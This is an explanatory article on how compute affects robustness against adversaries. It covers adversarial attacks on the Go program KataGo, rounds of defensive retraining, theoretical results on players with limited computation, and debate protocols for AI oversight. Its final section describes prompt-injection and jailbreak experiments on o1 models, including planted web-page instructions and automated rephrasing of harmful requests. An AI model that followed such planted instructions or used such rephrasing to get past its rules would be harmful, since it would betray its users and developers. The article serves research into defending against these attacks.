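An attacker that needs to win only half its games never needs more than 100% of the compute used to train the program, because it can repeat that training and get an equally strong player. An attacker that can copy the network needs no training compute. KataGo's networks are free to download, so for KataGo this percentage is informative only at win rates above 50%.

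Inference-compute robustness is how fast a program's results against a given adversary improve as it searches more. Tseng and colleagues compare this rate with the program's improvement against a copy of itself whose search stays fixed. The program's overall robustness is its slowest rate of improvement against any opponent, so it can't be higher than the rate against the copy. If results against an adversary improve much more slowly than that, the program has a weakness that search is slow to correct. KataGo's usual gain is large, an estimated 150 to 250 Elo points for doubling its speed, according to its public training log.

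The researchers add a standard that doesn't involve compute. A program is human-robust if it never loses a game that a person of ordinary skill would reliably have saved by taking over for a few moves. Every program they tested fails this standard. An amateur can defend against the ring attacks almost every time by capturing the small group inside the ring before the ring is in danger.

### Training on known attacks

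In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of its training games from handmade positions with rings, based on the original adversary's strategy. Go players online found further examples, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent. The weakness took several hundred million training steps to fade, but *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that the May 2023 network, playing without search, won 94.1% of 2,000 games against the original adversary.

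Wang and colleagues then trained their adversary further against the May 2023 network, and it won 47% of its games when KataGo used 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues attacked the December 2023 network, which had received more than three times as much ring training as the May network. They trained one of their adversaries starting from the existing ring adversary, and it won 65% of its games at 4,096 visits with a new kind of ring.

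Another adversary started from an early version of the original, before it had discovered rings, and found a different weakness. It won 91% of its games when this KataGo network used 512 visits, eight times what the network needs to play at a superhuman level. Training the adversary took 6% as much compute as training KataGo.

This adversary sets up a position in which KataGo gives away two stones and then needs to capture one in return. The rules forbid any move that recreates an earlier whole-board position, which blocks the recapture. So one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life, which is a disaster for KataGo. The mistake is strange because KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network has an input that marks the forbidden moves. Giving away the two stones would not have helped KataGo even without the rule.

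In February 2024 KataGo's developer added positions from both attacks to its training data. By May the ring adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had dropped from 65% to 3%, and the gift adversary won none of 200 games at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues then took the adversary that had attacked the May 2023 network and trained it for another 293 GPU-days against the May 2024 one. It learned to build a larger, more elongated ring, and won 75% of its games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. Including all the earlier training it built on, the adversary had used 9% as much training compute as KataGo. Its win rate was still rising when they stopped training it.

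The defence made some attacks harder for people to copy. Pelrine, who had won almost every game with the original ring attack, needed more than 20 attempts to win with a new ring attack against the December 2023 network at 512 visits. Pelrine could win with the gift attack at one visit but not at 256 or more. However, Pelrine needed only three attempts to win with the larger ring at 4,096 visits.

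### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developer could add an attack to the training only after someone had found it. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained the network and its adversary in turn. They started with the 2022 network that had lost to the original adversary and trained it to beat that adversary. Then they trained the adversary to beat the improved network, and repeated the cycle nine times. Each time they trained the network, it played 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself to preserve its general strength.

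Each defender quickly learned to win more than 95% of its games against the latest adversary when using 256 visits, and it could still beat the earlier ones. The final defender was only modestly weaker than the original network in ordinary play, by 107 Elo points at 4,096 visits, and was still clearly superhuman.

The ninth adversary trained against this final defender, which received no further training. The adversary won 59% of its games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Its training, including what it inherited from earlier adversaries, took 26% as much compute as the defender's. The defender's total includes the compute used to train the adversaries it had practised against.

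To imitate an outside attacker, who would not have those earlier adversaries, the researchers took the early version of the original adversary and trained it only against the final defender. It rediscovered the ring, in a form held together by loose links that are normally safe. When it finally threatens to cut one of them, the defender protects that link, and the adversary captures the whole ring on the next move. This adversary used 5% of the defender's compute and won 81% of its games at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096. A second adversary, which started from the finished ring adversary, passes for its first few moves. It won 91% at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096.

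These two adversaries and the gift adversary used 600 visits while their opponents used 512, but the extra search does not fully explain their wins. They won between 55% and 91% of their games against the same 512-visit opponents when they used only 64 visits, and between 13% and 29% when they used no search.

All nine adversaries built rings, which differed in size, position and the stones inside them. A person who can defend against one ring can almost certainly defend against the others, but the networks did not generalise this way. In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu explains why. Adding examples by hand has corrected the vast majority of positions that KataGo used to misjudge. But the outcome of a fight depends on how many groups are involved, how many liberties each has, which liberties they share and how large their enclosed spaces are. Each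 factor multiplies the number of cases, so the network will still misjudge some large ring with an unusual combination. Wu regards the underlying problem as unsolved.

### A network that sees the whole board

Wu suggested that the weakness comes from networks that pass information between neighbouring points. Tseng and colleagues tested this by replacing KataGo's network with a vision transformer, which can pass information directly between distant parts of the board. They trained it from scratch by self-play for 563 GPU-days. The resulting program won two of three games against professionals, and they estimate that it is roughly as strong as the best humans with 65,536 visits.

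The original adversary, which had never trained against this program, won 2.5% of its games against it at 512 visits. An adversary with further training won 78% at 65,536 visits, again using rings of stones. A conventional network trained by the same method developed the same weakness. Both kinds of network became more vulnerable to the original adversary as they grew stronger.

The transformer's adversary used 2,632 GPU-days in total, or 467% of the 563 GPU-days used to train the transformer. The percentage is high mostly because the transformer took so little compute to train, so it overstates how robust the transformer is. The original attack on KataGo took 2,223 of the adversary's GPU-days, and adapting it took only 409. Someone without the original adversary could have repeated the transformer's training instead and won half the games.

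The transformer had only 16 layers, so a much deeper one might do better. Tseng and colleagues doubt that a slightly deeper one would, because the program also misjudges rings on small boards, where there is less distance to cover. In one 11×11 position that Black was winning, the program with 512 visits gave White an 80% chance of winning. When the researchers changed one stone to break the ring, that estimate dropped to 2%.

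A mixture of the two designs may resist attack better. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, inserted transformer layers at intervals into a conventional network to make ResTNet. They took 24 positions from the original adversary's games, each already containing a ring, and played each one 30 times. The adversary beat the conventional network in 70% of these games and ResTNet in 24%.

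This adversary had not trained against ResTNet, and rarely losing to an old attack is poor evidence of safety. Tseng and colleagues' transformer also did well against the original adversary but then lost to an adapted one. Ju and colleagues trained both networks on a million human games, so their test doesn't show whether ResTNet would avoid the weakness if it learned by self-play. ResTNet also still evaluated the positions poorly. Its average squared error in predicting who would own each point was 1.07, compared with 2.58 for the conventional network and about 1 for a network that predicted that every point was undecided.

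KataGo has changed a great deal since Tseng and colleagues attacked its May 2024 network. They chose that network partly because the larger ones KataGo was starting to release would have taken extra engineering work to run. According to KataGo's log, a still larger network followed in April 2026, and in August the project began moving its self-play to transformers, which are stronger and more efficient than all earlier models. The log includes no tests against adversaries, and its ratings come only from games between KataGo networks. The results for the May 2024 network may therefore not hold for the current program, but the defeat of the earlier transformer is a reason to doubt that the new design alone makes KataGo safe.

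### Where extra search helped

The defended programs gained very different amounts from extra search, depending on the adversary. The last column of the table gives the change in Elo points per doubling of search, calculated from each pair of win rates. The first row shows the original attack for comparison. Its share of KataGo's training compute is lower than the 14% given by Wang and colleagues because Tseng and colleagues estimated that KataGo's training used more compute.

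| Program attacked | Adversary | Share of victim's training compute | Adversary's win rate, less search | Adversary's win rate, more search | Victim's Elo gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | Original ring | 10% | 97.3% at 4,096 visits | 72% at 10 million | 41 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | New ring | 13% | 65% at 4,096 | 27% at 65,536 | 70 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 9% | 75% at 4,096 | 56% at 65,536 | 37 |
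| Nine-round defender | Ninth adversary | 26% | 59% at 4,096 | 42% at 65,536 | 30 |
| Nine-round defender | Newcomer with loose links | 5% | 81% at 512 | 4% at 4,096 | 268 |
| Nine-round defender | Newcomer that passes first | 9% | 91% at 512 | 5% at 4,096 | 304 |

Extra search helped at least as much against the two new adversaries as it usually does against an ordinary opponent. With eight times as much search, a program that had usually lost won about 95% of its games. The gift attack also became much less effective above 1,024 visits. The punishment for falling into that trap always comes within a few moves, whereas an adversary can delay capturing a ring almost indefinitely.

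The first four adversaries in the table are more dangerous because each doubling of search gained the victim only 30 to 70 points. Against the ninth adversary, the final defender would need about 25 doublings beyond 65,536 visits to win 99% of its games. That is around two trillion visits a move, which would take a powerful home computer more than 20 years per move. This estimate is imprecise because it extends a trend measured over only four doublings, but even if the trend were much steeper, the defender would need an impractical amount of search.

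The ninth adversary had never trained against an opponent using more than 512 visits, yet it won 42% of its games against one using 128 times as many. An attacker can thus train with little compute against a shallow search and still have a good chance of beating a deep one.

Tseng and colleagues could not explain why some attacks keep working when the Go program searches more. The adversaries behind these attacks had usually trained for longer, and most started from an adversary that could already beat a strong network. Adversaries that started otherwise had stopped improving, but this doesn't prove that they must fail against high search, because the original adversary also made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked.

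### Defending is cheap once the attack is known

Over the nine rounds, training the defenders took 282 GPU-days and training the adversaries took 5,114, or 18 times as much. In the fourth round, the defender took 8 GPU-days and the adversary that followed took 1,195. A defender trains against a finished adversary, so it sees the trap in game after game and only has to learn how to respond. An adversary has to discover the trap, and its training also involves running the victim's search in every game.

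KataGo's own defence probably also took little compute. Training from the last network trained without ring positions to the May 2024 version took about 18,400 GPU-days. If a few tenths of a percent of that went into games starting from attack positions, those games used a few dozen GPU-days. The latest attack took 293 GPU-days on top of the adversary's earlier training, or about three days on a hundred GPUs.

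Whether these compute requirements favour the defender depends on how much harm a single defeat would do. If losing a few games is acceptable, the defender can wait for an attack, collect examples and correct the mistake with much less compute than the attacker used. Tseng and colleagues suggest also updating the program while an adversary is still learning to exploit it. If even one loss is unacceptable, the defender must do the compute-intensive search for attacks itself. It must also find every serious weakness, because an attacker needs only one to win.

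Attackers can also build on earlier work. Adapting the ring adversary to KataGo's May 2023 network took 1,155 GPU-days. Adapting the result took 1,098 GPU-days for the December 2023 network and 293 for the May 2024 network. The compute required did not rise even though KataGo was training on more and more attacks.

### Training against a population of opponents

The nine-round method trained one adversary at a time, each starting where the last had stopped, which may be why they all kept using rings. The new adversaries started elsewhere and found different kinds of ring, while the gift adversary, which also had an early starting point, found an attack that didn't use rings. A program trained against many different opponents might learn a more general defence.

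Tseng and colleagues consider such population methods promising but did not test them. One example is the league that DeepMind used to train AlphaStar, its program for the video game StarCraft II. Some players in the league train mainly to expose the weaknesses of others, and the main players must play well against both old and new opponents.

Policy-space response oracles, another population method, follow a more formal cycle:

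1. Play the strategies in the population against each other and record the results.
2. Use the results to work out how often to play each strategy, so that the mixture is as hard as possible for the others to exploit.
3. Train a new strategy to beat that mixture.
4. Add it to the population and repeat.

If the third step always found the best possible reply, the process would continue until no reply could beat the mixture. In Go, training finds only a good reply, so the process could stop with serious weaknesses still undiscovered. Training-compute robustness has no measurable lower bound for the same reason.

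The nine-round experiment gives an idea of how much compute this would take in Go. Its adversaries took an average of 568 GPU-days each, so a hundred of them would take about 57,000, compared with 41,500 for all the training behind KataGo's May 2024 network. Training the defenders would add to that. Playing the hundred against each other would take much less compute than finding them. Even at a hundred games for each of the 4,950 pairings, the total would be less than half a million games, while KataGo's volunteers have generated more than 106 million.

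A population of adversaries is also only as useful as it is varied. A hundred adversaries that all build slightly different rings would not reveal the gift attack, and Wu's argument suggests that they might not even cover all the ways to build a ring. Tseng and colleagues also mention methods that aim directly at an equilibrium, as the strongest poker programs do. One such method has worked in Stratego, a board game with a far larger tree of possible games than Go.

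### Could enough training make attacks unaffordable?

A defence could succeed without removing every weakness if finding the remaining ones took too much compute. That depends mainly on whether the compute needed to find the next attack keeps rising as the defender trains against more attacks.

In the nine-round experiment the adversary's training took 238 GPU-days in the first round and 1,005 in the last, which is growth of about 20% a round. Suppose this continued. After another 25 rounds, an attack would cost about 100,000 GPU-days. The defender has to pay for every round, and if each costs g times as much as the one before, the total over many rounds is close to

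total cost = cost of the latest attack × g / (g − 1)

With g = 1.2, the defender needs about six times as much compute as the latest attack. To make attacks too compute-intensive for an attacker with 100,000 GPU-days, it would need about 600,000 GPU-days, more than 14 times the compute used for KataGo's May 2024 network. A defender with far more resources than its opponents could do this.

The 20% figure is weakly supported, however, because the compute needed for an attack rose and fell between rounds. The researchers also stopped some runs early, so the adversaries did not all reach the same strength. The compute needed to adapt the ring adversary to KataGo's successive networks did not grow at all. If each correction covers only one of a practically endless number of rings, the next attack may remain feasible however many rounds of training the defender completes.

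The best evidence on the other side is that both new adversaries failed at 4,096 visits. The first used 1,401 GPU-days of compute. The original adversary used 2,223 and won 97% of its games at that level. The second new adversary used 2,434 in total and did hardly better than the first. Nine rounds of training may therefore have considerably increased the compute an outsider needs for a strong attack, but nobody knows by how much, because neither new adversary succeeded.

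Better ways of finding attacks would change how much compute both attackers and defenders need. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that finds situations where a program performs badly, without having to train an adversary. A defender could use such a method to collect many more examples of these situations with the same compute, and Tseng and colleagues see finding more varied attacks with less compute as one of the main routes to a robust Go program. An attacker could use the method too, so it would help the defender most if the program has few enough weaknesses for the defender to find them all.

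On small boards, it may be possible to correct all of a program's mistakes. The adversaries won with their characteristic attacks only on boards of at least 11×11, and some needed 15×15. Wu believes, but has not proved, that KataGo has found most of the best opening lines on an 8×8 board. In the interview with Go Magic, however, he says that 9×9 is still far from solved, even after months of training a network for that size alone. On the full 19×19 board, a defender can't count on correcting every mistake.

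## Mathematical results on players with limited computation

An adversary cannot exploit a player that never makes a mistake. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that in any finite game where one side's gain is the other's loss, each player has a strategy that guarantees at least a certain average result, called the value of the game, against every opponent. The guarantee holds even if the opponent knows the strategy in advance.

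Checkers ends in a draw if both sides play perfectly. A University of Alberta team led by Jonathan Schaeffer proved this in 2007, after 18 years of work and roughly 10^14 calculations on an average of about 50 computers. The proof covers only a small fraction of the roughly 5 × 10^20 possible positions, because a player needs just one good reply to each possible opposing move to hold the draw. The team's program could also look up the result in a database once ten pieces were left.

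### Exploitability in poker

Poker players can't see each other's cards, so a player who always bets with strong hands and folds weak ones gives away information. A good strategy therefore has to randomise. Its quality can be measured by its exploitability, which *Computing Approximate Equilibria in Sequential Adversarial Games by Exploitability Descent* (Lockhart, Lanctot and colleagues, 2019) defines as the amount an opponent could gain by switching to the best possible reply. For example, someone who plays rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each loses on average to an opponent who always plays paper. The opponent wins 40% of the games and loses 30%, so the exploitability is 0.1 points per game.

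The standard way to lower exploitability in poker is counterfactual regret minimisation. A program plays both sides and repeats these steps:

1. At each decision, calculate what every available action would have earned against the opponent's current strategy.
2. Subtract what the player's own current strategy earned. The difference is the regret for that action.
3. Add the regret to a running total, weighted by how likely chance and the opponent are to bring about that decision.
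4. In the next round, choose among the actions with positive totals, in proportion to those totals.

A player that loses a point by choosing scissors against rock has a regret of 2 for paper, which would have won a point, and 1 for rock, which would have tied. In the next round, it plays paper with probability 2/3 and rock with probability 1/3. The strategy may keep swinging back and forth, but its average over all rounds approaches one that no opponent can exploit. The number of rounds that guarantees an exploitability of ε grows as 1/ε², so reducing exploitability by a factor of ten may take a hundred times as much compute.

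In 2015 another Alberta team, led by Michael Bowling, used a faster variant to solve heads-up limit hold'em, a two-player form of poker with fixed bet sizes. The calculation ran on 4,800 processor cores for 68 days, or about 900 core-years. Even the best possible opponent gains less than a thousandth of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets) per hand against the resulting strategy. The team could calculate this figure because a computer can search the whole game for the best reply, which is impossible in chess or Go.

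### Perfect play on larger boards

Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that any algorithm for perfect play in chess, generalised to boards of any size, needs time that grows exponentially with board size. Jones's Hex results show similar growth on small boards. If training compute kept rising sevenfold with each step in board size, a 19×19 board would need about 280 million times as much as a 9×9 one.

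The theorem describes how the required computation grows with board size, not how much any particular board requires. Generalised checkers also takes exponential time, yet Schaeffer's team solved the ordinary 8×8 game. Ordinary chess has something like 10^44 legal positions, about 10^24 times as many as checkers, so the same approach is infeasible for chess. The guarantee for perfect play therefore does not apply to the chess and Go programs described earlier.

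### How much memory it takes to outguess an opponent

A finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states, is a simple model of a limited player. Each state prescribes a move, and the opponent's move determines the next state. The number of states measures how much the player can remember about the game so far.

Matching pennies is the simplest game in which this matters. Two players each show heads or tails. The predictor wins if the coins match, and the hider wins if they differ. A hider who tosses a fair coin every round wins half the time against any predictor. An automaton can't do this, because its moves follow from its states. A hider limited to automata can only pick one at random before the match, and a predictor with more memory might then learn its pattern.

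Ben-Porath (1991), in *Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, worked out how much more memory is enough. Suppose the hider's automaton has n states and the predictor's has Q(n). If

ln Q(n) / n → 0 as n grows,

the predictor's advantage disappears, and each side wins half the rounds in the limit. This covers every polynomial, so even n^100 states are too few for a lasting advantage. The predictor's memory has to grow exponentially with the hider's. The result holds for all repeated games in which one side's gain is the other's loss.

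The hider's defence is to draw a random sequence of n heads and tails and repeat it forever, which takes n states. Each time the sequence starts again, the predictor is in one of its Q states. From any given state, its guesses about n random tosses do no better than chance, whatever rule it uses. The probability of getting at least a fraction ½ + a of them right is at most e^(−2a²n), so

probability that any of the Q states does this well ≤ Q × e^(−2a²n)

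A hider with 1,000 states faces at most a 0.2% risk that a predictor with a million states can guess 60% of the sequence. With 2,000 states, the hider has the same protection against a predictor with about 500 trillion states. Doubling the hider's memory therefore offsets an almost 500-million-fold increase in the predictor's number of states.

A predictor exponentially larger than the hider wins. *Playing odds and evens with finite automata* (Makarov, 2020) describes Ben-Porath's construction as guess and check. The predictor plays the perfect reply to the first automaton on a list of all those with n states. If it loses a round, the hider is not using that automaton, and the predictor moves on to the next. For n = 10, the list has about 10^24 entries. Makarov shortened it by noticing that a perfect reply wins every round, so it depends only on what the hider does after losing. There are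 at most about 20,000 such patterns for n = 10, though the predictor needs several copies of each.

A predictor needs close to 2^n states to win almost every round. *Complexity and Effective Prediction* (Neyman and Spencer, 2008) sharpened an earlier theorem of Neyman's to show how the result changes around this threshold. A predictor with 2.001^n states wins practically every round when n is large. One with 1.999^n states wins slightly fewer, so there is no sudden jump at 2^n. In games with more moves, the 2 is replaced by the number of moves available to whichever player has fewer. Neyman and Spencer left open how well a predictor does with far fewer states, such as 1.2^n.

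### What knowing the opponent is worth

The exponential requirement arises almost entirely because the predictor doesn't know which automaton the hider has chosen. Makarov and Ben-Porath also state how much memory is enough when the predictor knows more.

| What the predictor knows about the hider | States the predictor needs | With n = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| The whole automaton | n | 20 |
| Everything except its starting state | At most n² | At most 400 |
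| Only that it has n states | Slightly more than 2^n | A million or more |

The adversary could practise on a fixed copy of KataGo, so its situation matches the first row. This is consistent with how little training compute it needed.

The numbers themselves don't apply to Go or chess. Ben-Porath limits only how complicated a strategy may be, and assumes that players can choose freely among all strategies up to that limit. For a real program, finding a good strategy takes most of the compute. A hider in matching pennies can also protect itself by moving at random, but a Go program that did so would lose. Finally, doubling the predictor's memory in matching pennies gains almost nothing until the memory is exponentially large, whereas every doubling of compute helped in the Hex experiments and in the game of drawing random numbers.

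Secrecy also matters in games where each move changes the situation for later rounds. *Stochastic Games with Limited Public Memory* (2025) proves that a player can do almost as well as possible over n rounds with a number of memory states that grows only as the logarithm of n. But in some games, no fixed number of states is enough if the opponent can see the player's memory.

### Small mixtures of strategies

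A player who has to randomise might need an unmanageable number of strategies to choose from. Lipton and Young, in *Simple Strategies for Large Zero-Sum Games with Applications to Complexity Theory*, proved that a short list is nearly as good. Suppose results range from 0 to 1 and the opponent has c strategies. Then there is a list of

k = ln(c) / (2ε²)

strategies such that a player who picks one of them at random, with equal chances, scores within ε of the value of the game against any opponent.

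The proof draws k strategies at random from the best possible mixture. For each of the opponent's strategies, the probability that this sample does worse than the value by more than ε is less than 1/c. The expected number of opposing strategies that hold the sample that far below the value is therefore less than 1, so at least one possible sample has no such strategies against it.

Because k grows with the logarithm of c, the opponent gains little from having more options. If it can use any program up to b bits long, it has about 2^b strategies, and a player who accepts a loss of 5 percentage points needs about 139b strategies. Doubling the maximum program length therefore only doubles the number of strategies the player needs.

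This guarantee is too weak to be useful for real programs. A modest neural network with ten million 16-bit parameters has 160 million bits, so the formula gives a list of about 22 billion strategies. A much shorter list might be enough, but the theorem doesn't show how to find it, because the proof starts from the ideal mixture that the player is looking for. In *On the complexity of succinct zero-sum games*, Fortnow, Impagliazzo and colleagues studied this difficulty for huge games with a compact description. Their method finds nearly optimal strategies quickly only if it can use a subroutine that instantly solves problems in NP, a class that includes many hard search problems. Training a Go program against a population of adversaries is an attempt to find such a list of strategies by trial and error.

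Lipton and Young also used the theorem to show that one short test can expose errors in every circuit that is much too small for its task. For any yes-or-no question about strings of n bits, let C be the size of the smallest circuit that always answers correctly. For any size s below about C/(27n), there is a fixed list of 9s inputs on which every circuit of size s gets at least a sixth wrong. If judging Go positions perfectly takes a vastly larger network than today's, a single list of positions would expose serious errors in every current program, however its developers trained it. Nobody knows how large a network perfect judgment requires, so the size of this effect in Go is also unknown.

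### Preparing before the game

Players usually have far more time before a game than during it. *Modeling Precomputation In Games Played Under Computational Constraints* (Orton, 2021) models how they can use that time. Each player has a normal strategy that is fast enough for the game and a stronger one that is too slow. Before the game, the player can use the slow strategy to work out moves for chosen positions and memorise them, with a small penalty for each position. If one of these positions arises, the player makes the memorised move at once.

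A player doesn't have to prepare the whole game. It can play memorised moves until it has a clear advantage and then win with its normal strategy. How many positions this takes depends on how predictable the opponent is. Orton proves that it is enough to memorise

L × (1 − ε) × e^(H/ε)

positions, where L is the maximum length of the game, ε is the share of the benefit that the player is willing to give up, and H is the entropy (a measure of unpredictability) of the positions in which the player first gains its advantage. Against an opponent that always makes the same moves, H is 0 and fewer than L positions are enough. An opponent that chooses at random between two moves on ten occasions creates 1,024 different lines.

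A player must therefore be unpredictable to do well against prepared opponents, whereas in the theory of perfect play a chess player never needs to randomise. But a player that varies its moves can't always choose the one it thinks best.

Orton measured this trade-off by playing Stockfish against itself. One copy had 10 milliseconds per move during the game and 50 for preparation. Its opponent had 10 milliseconds per move and chose randomly between its two top moves, favouring the better one to a degree that Orton varied. Preparation worked very well against a predictable opponent and less well as the randomness increased. Randomness helped the opponent until it would play a move that was a whole pawn worse about 27% of the time. Beyond that, it lost more from bad moves than it gained from being unpredictable. White benefited more from preparation than Black, partly because Black has to memorise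 more variations to prepare equally far ahead.

This model is closer than the other models to the experiments on real programs, because it uses an actual chess engine and its main assumption, that the attacker can study the opponent's program in advance, also held for the attacks on KataGo. However, the thinking times were extremely short, and preparation used only five times as much time per move as play. Orton's players also memorise individual positions, while an adversary's neural network learns a plan that works in positions it has never seen. The ring attack succeeded in thousands of different games, so randomising between good moves would probably protect a Go program much less than it protects a chess engine against a memorised list.

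### Debate as a game that favours the honest side

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a game whose rules, unlike those of chess and Go, are meant to favour one side. Two AI systems debate a question that is too hard for a person to answer directly. One defends the right answer and the other a wrong one, and a human judge picks the winner. The aim is to make honesty the winning strategy, so that people can use the verdicts to train systems more capable than themselves. The original analysis assumed that both debaters had unlimited compute.

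*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removed that assumption for the honest side. In its simplest protocol, one debater writes out every step of its reasoning, the other points to a single step it considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If the answer is false, at least one step must be wrong, and an honest opponent can find it by redoing the work. If every step is right, a dishonest opponent has no error to point to. For reasoning of T steps, the honest side needs compute roughly proportional to T × log T, even if the dishonest side has unlimited compute, and the number of human judgements does not grow with T.

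Here a weaker player can reliably hold off a much stronger one, because extra compute cannot make a wrong step correct. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that a judge needs to read at most log₂(s) + 3 bits to settle any question that a circuit of s logic gates can answer, which is 33 bits for a billion gates. This result again assumes that the debaters have unlimited compute.

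The 2023 protocol requires a complete argument that people could in principle check step by step, and debaters who can write it out. The debaters must also predict accurately how people would judge each step, and those judgements must be right. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras allow for judgements that vary from person to person, provided that small changes in them have only a limited effect on the final answer. The number of judgements then stays constant but can be very large. With the published constants, settling one disputed step takes about 20 million judgements even in a favourable case, though the protocol was not designed to minimise that number.

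### When neither side can find the mistake

Writing out a full argument is impractical for hard questions, so debaters would like to break a claim into parts and examine only the disputed ones. Barnes and Christiano held debates between people on physics questions and report in *Debate update* that a dishonest debater could often exploit this approach by building an argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate.

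Their simplest illustration uses a large number that is the product of two secret primes. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, so both debaters know that it has factors. The liar claims that it has none, and splits this into the claims that there is no factor below some number X and none above it. One of these is false, but the honest debater would have to factor the number to know which, and that is far beyond any ordinary computer. The liar can keep splitting claims with almost no computation. Checking steps at random doesn't help much. If one step in a thousand is wrong, ten checks find it 1% of the time.

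Barnes and Christiano don't expect this trick to fool a judge, who could learn to distrust arguments about factors. The physics arguments worried them more because they looked like honest ones. A liar builds such an argument by repeatedly picking a plausible claim that would support its answer and that has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. After enough repetitions, the liar has either reached a true claim or collected enough false ones to prove almost anything. Honest arguments in the same debates also ran to dozens of steps, and at many of those steps a single error could have invalidated the argument. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust only arguments that are short enough to check, or that stay valid unless many steps are wrong.

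### Estimating where the mistake might be

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, by Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), gives the honest critic an easier task. One debater, the prover, splits its claim into parts. The other, the estimator, gives each part a probability of being true and doesn't have to find the false one. The prover then picks a part whose probability it considers too high or too low, and the debate continues on that part. In the last round, a person judges the remaining claim directly. The prover earns points if it correctly predicts whether the estimator's probabilities are too high or too low.

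Suppose a liar splits its claim into ten parts, one of which is false, and neither the liar nor the estimator knows which one. The estimator gives each part a 10% chance of being false. Whichever part the liar picks is probably true, so the estimate for it is off by only a tenth and the liar gains very little. To gain more, the liar would have to know which part is false.

The estimator may need more compute than the prover, and how much more depends on the number of parts, q. The proof's upper bound includes a factor of q × 2^(3q), which is about 160,000 for five parts and 10 billion for ten. The bound also assumes that the estimator can run the prover's own strategy any number of times. This is realistic if both debaters are copies of one model, but not for a defender facing an opponent with better methods. The proof shows only that a good estimator exists. The procedure that constructs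 it requires the correct answers in advance, so in practice training would have to find the estimator some other way.

An honest prover can be sure of winning only if its argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the parts cause only a small doubt about the conclusion. If two thirds of all studies find that a drug works, a quarter of those would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, whereas one error is enough to break a proof with 100 essential steps. To keep liars from winning, the protocol rejects fragile arguments even when they are correct. A July 2026 revision of the preprint corrected an error in the main theorem by changing the definition of stability.

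In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that debate requires two debaters of equal ability, one of them truthful, and that these may not be available. They show how a judge can instead check a single untrusted AI system, if the result would stay the same when a small fraction ε of the human judgements behind it were wrong. In one version, the judge needs a number of spot checks proportional to 1/ε, and a cheating system with any realistic amount of compute still fails to fool the judge. No such method can work for every computation, because if the result depends on every judgement, the judge has to check them all.

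Chen, Kalai and Xi suggest making a result robust by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. A Go program has no comparable protection, because it can lose a game by misjudging a single ring of stones.

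## Language models that spend more compute to resist attack

Debate protocols protect a judge who can set the rules, but a language model in everyday use mostly reads text written by other people, some of whom want to mislead it. In a jailbreak, a user tries to get an answer that the developer's rules forbid. In a prompt injection, someone plants instructions in a web page or document that the model reads while working for somebody else. Attackers can use compute to search for text that works, while developers can use it to train the model to resist or to let it reason longer before answering.

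Larger models use more compute and are usually more capable, so comparing a small model with a large one can't separate the effect of compute from that of capability. The cleanest experiments use a single model and vary only how long it reasons.

### Longer reasoning in OpenAI's o1 models

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) ran such experiments on o1-preview and o1-mini, two OpenAI models from 2024. They did not train either model against the attacks, so any improvement came from the extra reasoning. They measured the defender's effort by the compute it used for reasoning. Depending on the attack, they measured the attacker's effort by the length of the text it supplied, or by the number of attempts it made, optimisation steps it ran or instructions it planted in a web page. These units are not comparable with the defender's,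 so the study gives no compute ratio between the two sides.

Most of the tasks had a clear right answer. In one group, the model had to solve a sum or a harder maths problem while ignoring a marked passage that the attacker controlled. The attacker succeeded if the model answered 42, the right answer plus one, or seven times the right answer. In another task, the model looked up a fact on a web page with planted instructions, and the attacker succeeded if the model printed a particular word.

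On the maths tasks, attacks succeeded more often when the attacker put in more effort, but at any fixed level of effort the success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned longer. On the web page task, the rate reached zero in most settings. However, o1-mini sometimes resisted attacks better with very little reasoning than with slightly more, probably because it could not yet work out what the attacker wanted it to do.

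Longer reasoning did little against some attacks. When an automated attacker rephrased requests for harmful information, it found a wording that worked within a few attempts at every reasoning level. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity, since much of this information also has harmless uses and the automated grader was stricter than OpenAI's own policy. If they are right, longer reasoning can't resolve these cases, because the rule itself is unclear. An attacker with unrestricted access to the model's internal representations also succeeded almost every time.

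Images were another exception. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) reports that a version of o1 that accepts images misclassified 46% of a set of deliberately altered images, and still misclassified 39% at the highest reasoning level.

Zaremba and colleagues also had 40 people attack o1-preview at five reasoning levels, without telling them which level they faced. The testers collected 20 successful attacks at each level and then tried them at the other four levels.

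| Reasoning level | Attacks from other levels that worked | Average attempts per success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (least) | 36% | 11.0 |
| 2 | 30% | 16.8 |
| 3 | 21% | 15.6 |
| 4 | 20% | 15.9 |
| 5 (most) | 19% | 22.6 |

The longest reasoning roughly doubled a human attacker's work. With only 20 successes per level, each average has a standard error of about a fifth of its value, so the three middle levels are indistinguishable. Doubling the work helps against casual misuse but would barely hinder someone willing to make 23 attempts.

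Attackers can also target the amount of reasoning a model does. Some attacks got o1-mini to reason less, which made it easier to mislead. But at most settings, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases where the model reasoned longest than in typical cases. Zaremba and colleagues think the model had got stuck in unproductive loops. Another possibility is that the hardest cases take longer and go wrong more often.

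### Replications and contrary findings

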